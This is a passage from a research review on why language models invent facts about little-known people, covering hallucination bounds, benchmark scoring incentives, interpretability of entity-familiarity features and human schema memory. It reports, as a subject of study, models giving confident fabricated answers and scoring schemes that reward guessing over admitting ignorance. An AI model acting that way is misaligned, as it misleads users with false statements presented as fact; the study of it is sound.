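where *n* is the number of training documents. The last term is tiny for a modern training set. The third term matters more, because it is small only if falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. For birthdays it would be 300/364, or 0.82, which would make the bound useless. A later version by Kalai and colleagues, which also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know", replaces it with 2/*m*, where *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, this is only about half a percentage point.

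The bound uses facts mentioned once in the training text to estimate how many other facts the text has missed. It does not imply that models get the once-mentioned facts wrong. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that memorises everything it has read, including facts it saw once, and otherwise makes random new statements. Its hallucination rate is close to the bound, so a much stronger general bound is impossible. Real models often fail to retain facts they have read once, which is a further source of error that the theorem leaves out.

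### What the theorem assumes

Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text contains no falsehoods, and that there are far more possible falsehoods than facts. They also assume that after training, every statement the model hasn't seen is equally likely to be true.

This last assumption fits birthdays quite well but is wrong for much of a biography. If most men in a village are fishermen, then "he was a fisherman" is a better guess about an unknown villager than "he was a dentist". Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that if many people always ate the same lunch in the same place, a model could learn their habits and might hallucinate less often. They also prove weaker results that allow some unseen statements to be more likely than others.

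The bound is therefore most informative about slots where general knowledge helps least. The occupation example has only three wrong answers, so 2/*m* is two thirds and the later version guarantees very little, even ignoring the unequal shares. The theorem explains why a pretrained model should produce many false birthdays, but not why a false occupation tends to be a common one, which the occupation example explains better.

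The theorem also assumes that the model is calibrated. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining is unlikely to produce such a model, because if a model gives too much or too little probability to the statements it rates as likely, a simple rescaling would lower its loss. OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 fit this argument, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem needs calibration over whole statements, which is much harder to measure.

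Poor calibration would not by itself make a model truthful. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep most of the earlier assumptions but drop calibration. They show that if a model gives any probability to statements outside its training text, nearly all of that probability can be expected to fall on falsehoods. A model that spreads it over many new statements will mostly produce false ones, because far more of them are false than true. If the model instead concentrates it on one new statement, that statement is almost certainly false too, because the model has no basis for choosing it. The overconfident model in the experiment with strangers was concentrating probability in this way.

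### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on the bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They controlled how often each fact appeared in the training data to vary the share of facts that appeared only once.

Miao and Kearns began with simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained them on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality itself. They treated it as a guide to which quantities should move together, since the exact relationship changed with the model and the data.

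They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with seven attributes, including hometown, college and employer. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once.

To test the role of calibration, researchers repeated 5% of the training biographies ten times near the end of training, which made the model too confident about those examples. In the smaller T5 model, hallucinations fell by about 40%, while accuracy stayed roughly the same. But the same late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and they improved by only 8 to 10% when the repetition came at the start. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots, so the 40% reduction may not apply to them.

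The experiments provide good evidence that facts seen once lead to more false statements, at least in small models. They provide less evidence about what happens when a user asks about a named person. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination by letting the models write freely, so a model could raise its score by writing about people whose facts it had learned well. A model asked about an obscure person can't switch to someone else. They tested prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" separately, and the repetition that reduced hallucination in free writing did little to improve accuracy on these prompts.

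The check was not fully independent either. The published paper identifies its two reviewers by initials and employer, and both match the researchers who proved the theorem.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to judge their models discourage this, because most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

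The occupation example shows how this works. Here are the expected results for 100 people about whom the model has stored nothing:

| Answer | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "footballer" | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Occupation drawn at random from the group's shares | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues prove, in a result they call trivial, that declining to answer is never the best response under this kind of marking, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. A birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Rules that subtract marks for errors would change how guessing and declining rank.

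They also found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications.

Marking that counts only right answers also seems to favour typical ones, although Kalai and colleagues don't discuss that. In the table, the model that calls everyone a footballer scores best. Pretraining rewards a model for giving "scientist" a suitable probability, but this marking rewards it for never answering "scientist" without some clue. If developers train or select models to do well on such tests, they will encourage models to fill each slot with the most common value.

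Like benchmarks, training on human preferences may create this pressure. Developers often train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores as a reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that because people often prefer confident, fluent answers, this reward can be higher for a plausible fabrication than for an admission of ignorance.

Direct evidence for the incentive argument is thin. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the work by Kalai and colleagues, described it in a talk as "entirely theoretical". The researchers did not train two otherwise identical models under different marking schemes and compare how often they guessed. Most benchmarks also measure a finished model, and it is unclear how strongly their marking affects training. The comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini shows that guessing can change a great deal while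 accuracy hardly changes. But those models differ in many ways, so we can't tell whether marking was the reason.

### Is the architecture to blame?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive argument. They hold that fabrication is built into the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. In their view, a transformer learns which words go together but has no contact with the things they describe. When the training text contains little about the subject of a prompt, such as the life of an obscure person, the model fills the gap with whatever continues the pattern. They argue that because the model has no internal state corresponding to ignorance, rewards can change its style but can't teach it when to stop.

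Kalai and colleagues also trace fabrication to pretraining, and they say it persists afterwards because of incentives. Changing how answers are scored would not give a model a birthday it never learned. The disagreement is about whether a model can learn when to decline to answer.

A transformer must always produce another word, as Ackermann and Emanuilov point out, but those words can be "I don't know." They accept that a model can learn to write this as one more pattern, so their argument depends on the claim that nothing inside the model indicates when the pattern is appropriate. The experiments with invented biographies count against that claim, because even a very small transformer was measurably less confident about strangers than about people it had learned about.

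Tests of larger models also count against the rebuttal. When Kim and colleagues merely told two models that they could say "I don't know", confabulations became rare, with no change to the architecture. Gemini 4 Argon also rarely guessed on AA-Omniscience. These results show that models can learn to abstain far more often than the rebuttal suggests, though they don't show that incentives caused the guessing.

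Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence comes from their "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each answer against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. They tested it on questions about American rivers and about philosophers, and no false answer got through. They also report that without the program, the model kept producing false answers even after prompting or fine-tuning gave it the option of abstaining.

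This shows that an external check works when the database contains the answer, but it doesn't rule out other ways to reduce fabrication. Errors that persist after fine-tuning may still have become much rarer. An external check is hard to apply to people who are rarely written about. A database of philosophers can confirm where Kant was born, but few databases include the career of a village doctor, so the program would have to block true statements about the doctor along with false ones.

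Ackermann and Emanuilov have stronger evidence for their warning that abstention depends on cues in the prompt. In *PhantomBench*, GPT-OSS expressed doubt about invented names when asked whether they existed, but usually supplied a location when the question assumed they did.

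## What happens inside a model when it meets an unfamiliar name?

A language model computes a large set of numbers, called activations, as it processes a prompt. These differ between familiar and unfamiliar names before the model starts its answer. Researchers have found this difference in several models but are less sure how it leads a model to answer or decline.

### How a model recalls a fact

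A transformer processes a prompt in a series of layers. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called the token's hidden state, and every layer adds to these numbers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token. Within each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's state to another's, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform each token's state separately.

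Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model recalls the answer in roughly three steps:

1. In the early layers, attention heads bring the parts of the name together at its last token, "Jordan". Neither part alone identifies the basketball player.
2. Through the early and middle layers, MLPs add attributes that go with the whole name, such as his sport.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the end of the prompt pick out the attribute that the sentence calls for and copy it to the final position, where the model predicts the next token.

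*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), among other studies, traced this pathway in earlier models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar pathway in Gemma 2. They ran the model on a prompt about something it knew, copied part of the hidden state into a run about something it didn't know, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the first run's prediction.

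The second step varies between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs play a key role in storing facts in GPT-type models, while Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

The model can still combine the parts of an unfamiliar name, but it has little to add beyond what the name itself suggests, such as a likely nationality. The rest of the prompt still indicates that the answer should be a sport. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the attention heads that extract attributes attend less to unknown names than to known ones, which presumably gives the other words in the prompt more influence over the answer.

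### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, handles unfamiliar names. The researchers tested it with an invented name, Michael Batkin. When they gave it only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". When they asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

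To see what made the difference, the researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million "features" take the place of the MLPs. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Michael Jordan or sport in general. They then mapped which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced the first word of its reply.

In the chat about Batkin, sport-related features pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly towards an apology. Features that respond to any chat prompt switch on these "can't answer" features, so the model declines to answer unless something stops it. Features for unfamiliar names add to this effect, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

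When the model meets Michael Jordan's name, features specific to him activate more general features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group of features, and the model replies "Basketball".

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is an intermediate case. When the researchers asked for one paper he had written, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper by other people. Several of the features for known entities and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. His name was familiar enough for the model to answer, but it did not have the title it needed, so it gave a plausible but false answer from the right field. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, the "known answer" features stayed inactive and the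 model declined to answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that such misfires can happen when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't quite fit Karpathy's case, since the model evidently connected him with deep learning, though it lacked the fact needed to answer the question.

As with Karpathy, the names of many less famous people may be familiar to a model even when particular facts about them are not. For example, a footballer may be named often in match reports that don't give his birthplace. If other models work like Haiku, they should fabricate details more readily about him than about a shopkeeper whose name appeared once in a local paper. GPT-4's results on Head-to-Tail fit this prediction, since it guessed least often about the most obscure entities.

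Not every model declines by default, however. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures whether models recognise particular names, found that the models it tested fell into two groups. One group often answered "unknown", while the other always wrote a confident-looking biography.

### Changing the features by hand

A map of features only suggests how the model works, so Lindsey and colleagues tested theirs by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

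| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | strengthen "known answer" features | names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Josh Batson | strengthen "known answer" features | fabricates an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | weaken "known answer" features | eventually declines |
| Michael Jordan | weaken "known answer" features | sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
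| Michael Jordan | strengthen "unfamiliar name" features | still doesn't decline |

Most of these results support the proposed circuit, but the last one does not. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from these successes. The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly and doesn't explain why attention heads attend to one token rather than another. The study shows that a circuit of this kind operates for a few names in one model, but it doesn't show how often the circuit accounts for a fabricated biography.

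### Familiarity in Gemma

Ferrando and colleagues had already found related features in Gemma 2, using a larger set of examples. They asked the model about attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. So "known" means the model could recall facts about the entity, which is a stricter test than having seen its name.

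The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For all four types of entity, some features were active almost exclusively on known entities and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. The features that best separated the two were in the middle layers. The top unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a song called "Turquoise Submarine".

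To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined to answer almost every time, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write to that feature's direction, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

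These features also affect recall. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made later attention heads attend less to the name, even when the name was well known. The effects also appeared, but more weakly, in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoder had learned its features from the base version of Gemma, before developers trained the model to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training used an existing signal. This is further evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's view that a transformer has no internal state corresponding to ignorance. The signal does not ensure that Gemma reports accurately on what it knows, though. The model still leaned towards "yes" when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity.

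### Does the model normally use these features?

Ferrando and colleagues changed Gemma's behaviour by adding a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. A change that large might cause refusals through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked this for the two published Gemma features. They confirmed the original findings that the features separated known from unknown entities and that strong steering raised the share of questions about unknown entities that the model declined, from 33% to 79%. But when they set the unknown-entity feature to a high value within its normal range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting the same feature far outside that range, at the same token, raised the share by 12 points.

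Che and Li also swapped feature values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Gemma declined the questions about unknown entities 28 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from an unknown entity to a known one reproduced 12% of that gap, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

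In another of their tests, Gemma was 11 percentage points more accurate when a question used something's common name, such as the video game title "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state at the end of the common name to the end of the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it. The information behind the gain is therefore in the hidden state, but not in this feature alone.

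A broader direction, calculated from the average difference between known and unknown entities, worked better in some tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value from an unknown entity to a known one reproduced 89% of the gap in declining to answer, but copying it from a known entity to an unknown one removed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. Che and Li suggest that later parts of the model may compensate for a change at a single token, so these tests could understate a direction's role.

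Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap between what can be detected in Gemma's activations and how the model behaves. From layer 5 onwards, a probe could perfectly separate questions about real entities from questions about invented ones. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. When the researchers added one direction that perfectly separated the two groups to the hidden state, the model even declined to answer less often. A separate program might therefore be able to use the activations to flag questions about invented entities, even when the model answers them.

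Some of the invented names in that study were obviously fake, such as "Norlandia", so a probe might partly respond to odd spelling. However, Galeone and colleagues could also separate obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, a measure of familiarity also separated known from unknown real names almost perfectly. The study found that a model's familiarity with a name is distinct from its reliability on facts about it, as in Karpathy's case, and saw the same pattern in two Gemma 4 models. Its results on the models' answers cover only athletes.

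In some small models, unfamiliarity may have almost no effect on whether the model declines to answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. All 147 questions it declined were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all the questions about such events named a year. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. The model seems to have declined because of the date in the question rather than because it lacked the answer.

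Kazei also found that pushing along certain directions in the model's late layers replaced most wrong answers with the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of these openings led to an actual refusal. In the rest, the model went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words worked just as well. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. These directions therefore affect how the reply begins and seem to have little to do with whether the model has stored the fact.

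Kazei found no single feature for confabulation in Qwen3-1.7B and suggests that the model confabulates when it tries to answer as usual but retrieves no stored fact. Similarly, the sport pathway in Haiku was active for Batkin even though the model declined to answer.

### Some slots are easier to fill than others

How often a model fabricates also depends on the kind of fact requested. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, suggest that this is because models can reach some values by a simple general rule. For certain relations, one formula approximates the step from any subject to its value:

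ô = W s + b

Here *s* is the model's internal representation of the subject, such as a landmark, and *ô* is the formula's estimate of the representation of the value, such as the country the landmark is in. *W*, a grid of numbers, and *b*, a list of numbers, are the same for every landmark. A formula of this form is called an affine map.

An affine map produces an output for any input. If a model uses something like one to get from a landmark to its country, it will produce something close to a country even for an invented landmark it has stored nothing about. No simple formula leads from a person to their father's name, so the model would need to have stored that particular fact. Lu and colleagues expect it to decline more often when it hasn't.

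To measure how well a formula fits each relation, they estimated *W* and *b* from three quarters of a set of real examples and tested them on the rest. Their score is

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

where *o* is the representation of the recorded value. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so the score shows how much closer the formula gets to the right direction than the subject's own representation does. Among the examples they give, the score ranges from 0.62 for a company's chief executive to 0.94 for a landmark's country.

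They then built SynthHal, a test with 200 questions about invented subjects for each of 15 relations. Seven of the relations concern ordinary people: father, mother, occupation, university, instrument, sport and playing position. Any specific answer counts as a hallucination. The researchers checked the invented subjects against Wikipedia and Wikidata and flagged only five of the 3,000 questions, but this check can't rule out private individuals who share a name with an invented person, such as Emily Brown.

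Across the 15 relations, four models answered more often when a relation's linearity score was higher, with correlations from .58 to .84. For example, one answer placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius, and another placed "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. When asked who Emily Brown's father was, Gemma replied that it had no information.

The overall rate depended heavily on the instructions. This table shows how often each model supplied a value for an invented subject:

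| Model | "Answer with a single short phrase" | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 27% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87% | 27% | 0% |

The main results come from tests that told the models to answer in a short phrase, which left little room to explain why they couldn't answer. Without that instruction, the correlation with linearity remained in three models, while Llama gave too few answers to test. When the researchers told the models to say "I don't know", they fabricated too few answers for a useful comparison.

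Lu and colleagues also examined 13,960 answers that differed from the recorded value for a real entity. Another model, with access to web search, judged 81% of them plausible for the slot, even if wrong for that subject. More linear relations tended to have a higher share of plausible answers, with correlations from .75 to .82.

The share of answers judged plausible, 81%, would probably be higher by an ordinary reader's standard, because the judge had to reject any personal name that doesn't belong to a publicly known person. For example, one model named the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin as "Salomon Menuhin". The judge had to call this implausible, though most readers would find it believable. Invented personal names always fail this test but wrong countries pass, which is part of the reason relations such as "is the father of" score lower.

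### Is linearity the cause?

Lu and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. Each main correlation is based on only 15 relations. They estimated the formula from real subjects and did not check whether a model applies it to invented ones. They also did not alter the model's internal representations to see whether the fabrications changed.

A simpler explanation is that models supply an answer when only a few answers are common. A landmark can be in only a limited number of countries, and some appear far more often than others, whereas a father could have almost any name. Relations with a few dominant answers may be easier both to fit with a formula and to guess.

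To test this, Lu and colleagues calculated the effective number of answers for each relation, e^H, where H is the entropy of the recorded values. In the earlier example with four occupations, H was 1.28, so the effective number was about 3.6, slightly below four because the shares were unequal. A statistical model using only the effective number of answers and the differences between the language models explained 61% of the variation in how often the language models answered. Adding linearity raised this to 65%, but linearity's contribution was no longer statistically significant (p = .088).

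Linearity remained significant under five alternative controls, such as the share of the most common value. It may still have a role of its own, or it may be how a model arrives at a common value. Fifteen relations are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

Neither explanation accounts well for fabricated birthdays, such as those DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, since no date is much more common than the rest. Perhaps his name, like Karpathy's, was familiar enough for the model to answer. SyntHal can't test this because none of its relations has a date as the answer.

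### When a commoner association wins

A model may also give a typical but false detail about a person even when its weights contain the true one. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe how this can happen when a question contains several conditions. The model follows the condition that dominates its training data and neglects another, which they call knowledge overshadowing.

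If someone asks a model about a nurse who won a national chess title, the model might describe a professional player's career and leave out the nursing, because most text about chess champions concerns professionals. The resulting account of her would be false, even though each detail could be true of some champion.

Zhang and colleagues report that models make such errors even when their training text contains only true statements. They trace the errors partly to imbalances in that text, and interpret them as a sign that models overgeneralise from the dominant pattern. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) examines how competing associations pass through a model's attention heads.

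According to *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), these errors increase with the logarithm of how much more common the dominant association is, so going from 10 to 100 times as common would add as many errors as going from 100 to 1,000 times. Errors also increase with model size, so a larger model won't necessarily solve this problem even if it stores more facts.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether models simply replace obscure people with famous ones, using 2,925 questions about scientists, each with a right and a wrong candidate. Every model instead made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The error rate fell from 34% to 17% for one version of Claude, and from 14% to 8% for one version of GPT. Perhaps the models had stored enough about famous scientists to rule them out.

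The study attributes the errors to more specific associations, such as those between a scientist and a field, award or institution, which can override the decisive detail in a question. If this is right, a model might well describe a little-known chemist at an institute famous for physics as a physicist.

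## How do people fill gaps in memory, and do models do the same?

People also fill gaps in their memory with what is usually true. Psychologists have studied this since the early twentieth century using stories, biographies, rooms and word lists, and some of their explanations closely resemble the statistical account of why language models give typical details. But in nearly all of these experiments, people had read or seen something and then forgotten part of it, whereas a model asked about someone who is rarely written about may never have stored anything about them.

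### From canoe to rowing boat

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett gave English students a folk tale of the Kathlamet, a people of the Pacific Northwest. He chose an unusual story to see what the students would add from their own background. They read it twice, wrote it down from memory about 15 minutes later, and tried again after days, months or even years. In *Remembering* (1932), Bartlett reported that their versions were more conventional than the original. One student turned paddling a canoe into rowing a boat. Bartlett gave many such examples but no error rates.

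Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, find two theories of recall in Bartlett's book. In his general discussion, Bartlett treated recall as pure reconstruction, in which an experience changes a person's schema but leaves no separate record, and the person later infers what must have happened. When he explained his data, however, he combined the schema with a memory of the particular event, because students also remembered odd details that no schema would supply.

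Brewer and Nakamura consider pure reconstruction fatally flawed as an account of human memory. Someone who has visited an office could infer from a schema for offices that it had a typewriter, but not that it was an Underwood. Yet pure reconstruction describes fairly well what a language model does when it has a schema for a kind of person but has stored nothing about the individual.

### One biography, two names

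In the experiment closest to a question about a person, Sulin and Dooling (1974, *Intrusion of a Thematic Idea in Retention of Prose*) gave all participants the same short passage about a wild and stubborn girl whose parents finally hired a private teacher. The girl was called Carol Harris, a made-up name, for some participants and Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, for others.

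A week later, participants judged whether various sentences had appeared in the passage. One sentence described the girl as deaf and blind, which the passage had never mentioned. In the figures textbooks usually give, 50% of the Helen Keller group thought they had read that sentence, compared with 5% of the Carol Harris group.

Brewer and Nakamura list this study among several in which such errors became more common with time. They suggest that people forget the details of a text first, so their answers depend increasingly on general knowledge. People can also add the false detail after reading. In *Episodic and Semantic Aspects of Memory for Prose*, Dooling and Christiaansen (1977) told some readers only just before the test that Carol Harris was really Helen Keller, and these readers made the error too.

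Helen Keller was deaf and blind, so the participants were wrong only about what the passage contained. A chatbot makes the same mistake if it summarises an article and adds a true fact that isn't in the article. A model that invents a life for a village doctor is instead in the position of the Carol Harris group, who hardly ever made the error.

The experiment doesn't quite establish a sharp difference between people and models, though it appears to show one. Few people would assume that an unknown girl was deaf and blind, since most girls are neither. To find out whether people also fill in details about strangers, the test would need a sentence typical of difficult children in general, such as one about complaints from a school.

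### An office without books

Brewer and Treyens (1981) studied memory for a room in *Role of Schemata in Memory for Places*. They had 86 psychology students wait briefly in what looked like an office, on the pretext that the equipment wasn't ready. The room had shelves but no books. It contained typical objects, such as a typewriter and a coffee pot, and some unusual ones, including a skull.

The researchers then took the students to another room and tested their memory. Of the 30 who wrote down everything they could remember, 29 listed the desk and the chair, eight listed the skull, and nine listed books. A psychology textbook from Macmillan also lists a filing cabinet, a telephone and a lamp among the objects that people falsely remembered.

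The students had never been in this office before, but they knew what offices usually contain. In that respect, they were like a model writing about an unfamiliar programmer. Unlike the model, they had seen what they were describing, and most of them did not report books.

Themantic Education's *Key Study*, a guide for students, raises the question of how to tell whether participants remembered the books or merely expected them. Brewer and Treyens also had participants rate how sure they were that they had seen particular objects, and had a separate group rate how strongly they would expect each object in such a room. Among objects that weren't there, participants tended to be surer they had seen the ones that the other group expected more strongly. Brewer and Nakamura point out that ratings of objects nobody saw must come from the office schema. But the ratings don't show whether participants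 falsely remembered an object or made a reasonable guess and reported it as a memory.

A schema can also make people leave things out. Hardly anyone wrote that the office had a ceiling. Brewer and Nakamura attribute this to the conversational rule that people don't tell others what they can take for granted.

More recent research by Lew and Howe found that people are more likely to falsely remember items that fit a schema, but are better at remembering items that don't.

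### Words that were never on the list

The most widely used laboratory test of false memory is the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task, which needs only lists of words. James Deese published the method in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott revived it in *Creating False Memories* (1995). Participants study a list such as "bed, rest, awake", in which every word is associated with a missing word, here "sleep", called the critical lure.

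In the first experiment, people recalled the lure 40% of the time immediately after studying lists of 12 words. In the second, which used more and longer lists, the rate was 55%. When later asked whether individual words had been on a list, people said yes to 72% or 81% of the lures, depending on whether they had first tried to recall the list. They said yes to genuine list words about as often.

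The rate of false memories depends heavily on the words people are given. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists, all designed to produce false memories, and found that some did so far more often than others.

Miller and Wolford (1999) questioned whether all these errors come from memory. They argued that people may need less evidence to accept a word that fits the theme of the list, so the errors could partly reflect how people decide rather than what they remember. A similar question applies to language models, because what a model has stored and how readily it gives an answer can vary separately.

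### How schematic is memory?

These experiments all make errors likely, so they can make memory look less reliable than it is. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) describe the view of memory in the research literature as rather pessimistic. The best-known objection to schema theory is Alba and Hasher's *Is Memory Schematic?* (1983). They reviewed the evidence for the theory's main claims: that people select what to remember, keep its meaning but not its wording, interpret it using what they already know, merge it with that knowledge, and reconstruct the rest at recall. They concluded that people retain much more detail than the theory allows, and that distortions are less common than it implies.

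Brewer and Nakamura defend a version of schema theory that allows for detailed memories. They argue that a schema can help preserve a genuine record as well as supply a guess. In experiments they cite, people remembered an obscurely written passage better if they saw its title before reading, but seeing the title afterwards helped much less. If the schema had only supplied guesses at recall, the timing should not have mattered.

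To measure how much of a memory is a guess, researchers also have to count false recalls. Suppose 80% of people who read a story correctly recall that a restaurant customer read the menu, but 30% of people whose story didn't mention this also "recall" it. Some of the 80% were probably guessing too. Two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether people remember typical or untypical actions better. Brewer and Nakamura found that one group had counted all correct answers, while the other had used false recalls to estimate the number of guesses and subtracted them. Without that subtraction, the two groups' recall results agreed well.

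Scores on questions about obscure people need the same kind of correction, which is the purpose of the no-knowledge baseline.

The delay before a test also explains some of the conflicting results. Soon after an event, people often recognise untypical details at least as well as typical ones. Later, once they have forgotten many of the specifics, they recognise typical details better. This supports Alba and Hasher on recent memories and schema theory on older ones.

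Brewer and Nakamura concede that the schema theory of their time did not explain how schemas develop or how the mind finds the right one for a new situation. It also didn't predict how much a schema would distort a particular memory.

### A weighted average

Bayesian accounts of memory, named after the rule for updating a belief with new evidence, predict that people fill gaps in an uncertain memory with general knowledge. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan (1991), in *Categories and Particulars*, asked people to remember the position of a dot in a circle. People seemed to divide the circle into quarters, and they placed the dot too close to a central point in its quarter. The researchers proposed that people combined an uncertain memory of the dot with knowledge of the region it was in.

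*A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory* (Hemmer and Steyvers, 2009) applied the same idea to familiar objects such as fruit and vegetables. People's memory of an object's size shifted towards the size they expected for that kind of object.

In the simplest version, a person has two sources of information about a number. The trace is what remains of the particular memory, and the prior is what they know about such cases in general. If the uncertainty in both follows a normal distribution, the best estimate is

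recall = w × trace + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = prior variance / (prior variance + trace variance)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD). The weight *w* is close to 1 when the trace is precise, and close to 0 when it is vague.

Suppose you once read that a woman founded her company at 50, and you know that founders of such companies are 35 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 years. The table shows the age you should recall if your memory trace is still centered on 50 but has become less precise.

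| SD of the trace | Weight of the trace | Recalled age | Typical error, trace alone | Typical error, trace and prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5 | 42.5 | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| 15 years | 0.1 | 36.5 | 15 years | 4.7 years |
| no trace | 0 | 35 | no estimate | 5 years |

This distortion is useful because using the prior reduces the average error, most of all when the trace is poor, as the last two columns show. But the errors fall mostly on unusual people. The method works well for a founder who really was 36, while it removes almost everything that made a founder of 50 unusual.

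The statement "She was 36" also sounds equally definite whether the number comes from a clear memory or almost entirely from the prior.

Occupations can't be averaged, so here the rule multiplies probabilities instead. Suppose someone has a faint memory of a woman from the earlier group of 40% footballers, 30% politicians, 20% musicians and 10% scientists, and that memory is three times as likely if she was a scientist as if she was anything else. The probability that she was a scientist rises from 10% to 25%, but "footballer" is still the best guess, at 33%. If the memory were ten times as likely for a scientist, "scientist" would be the best guess, at 53%. A person can therefore have some information about someone and still give the typical answer.

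*GENESIS* (2025), a computer model of human memory, simulates this kind of distortion with images. Its limited capacity for storing each image removes fine detail, so its reconstructions may depend more on patterns it learned earlier.

Of the theories of human memory, the Bayesian account most closely matches the statistics of pretraining. In both, the best guess about an individual, when nothing is known about them, is based on the population. But a Bayesian rememberer with no memory of a person would be exactly as uncertain as the population is varied, while the small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained were more confident than that about unfamiliar people. People may not follow the Bayesian formula exactly either, since it describes the best estimate and not how a brain reaches one.

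### Lance and the other burglars

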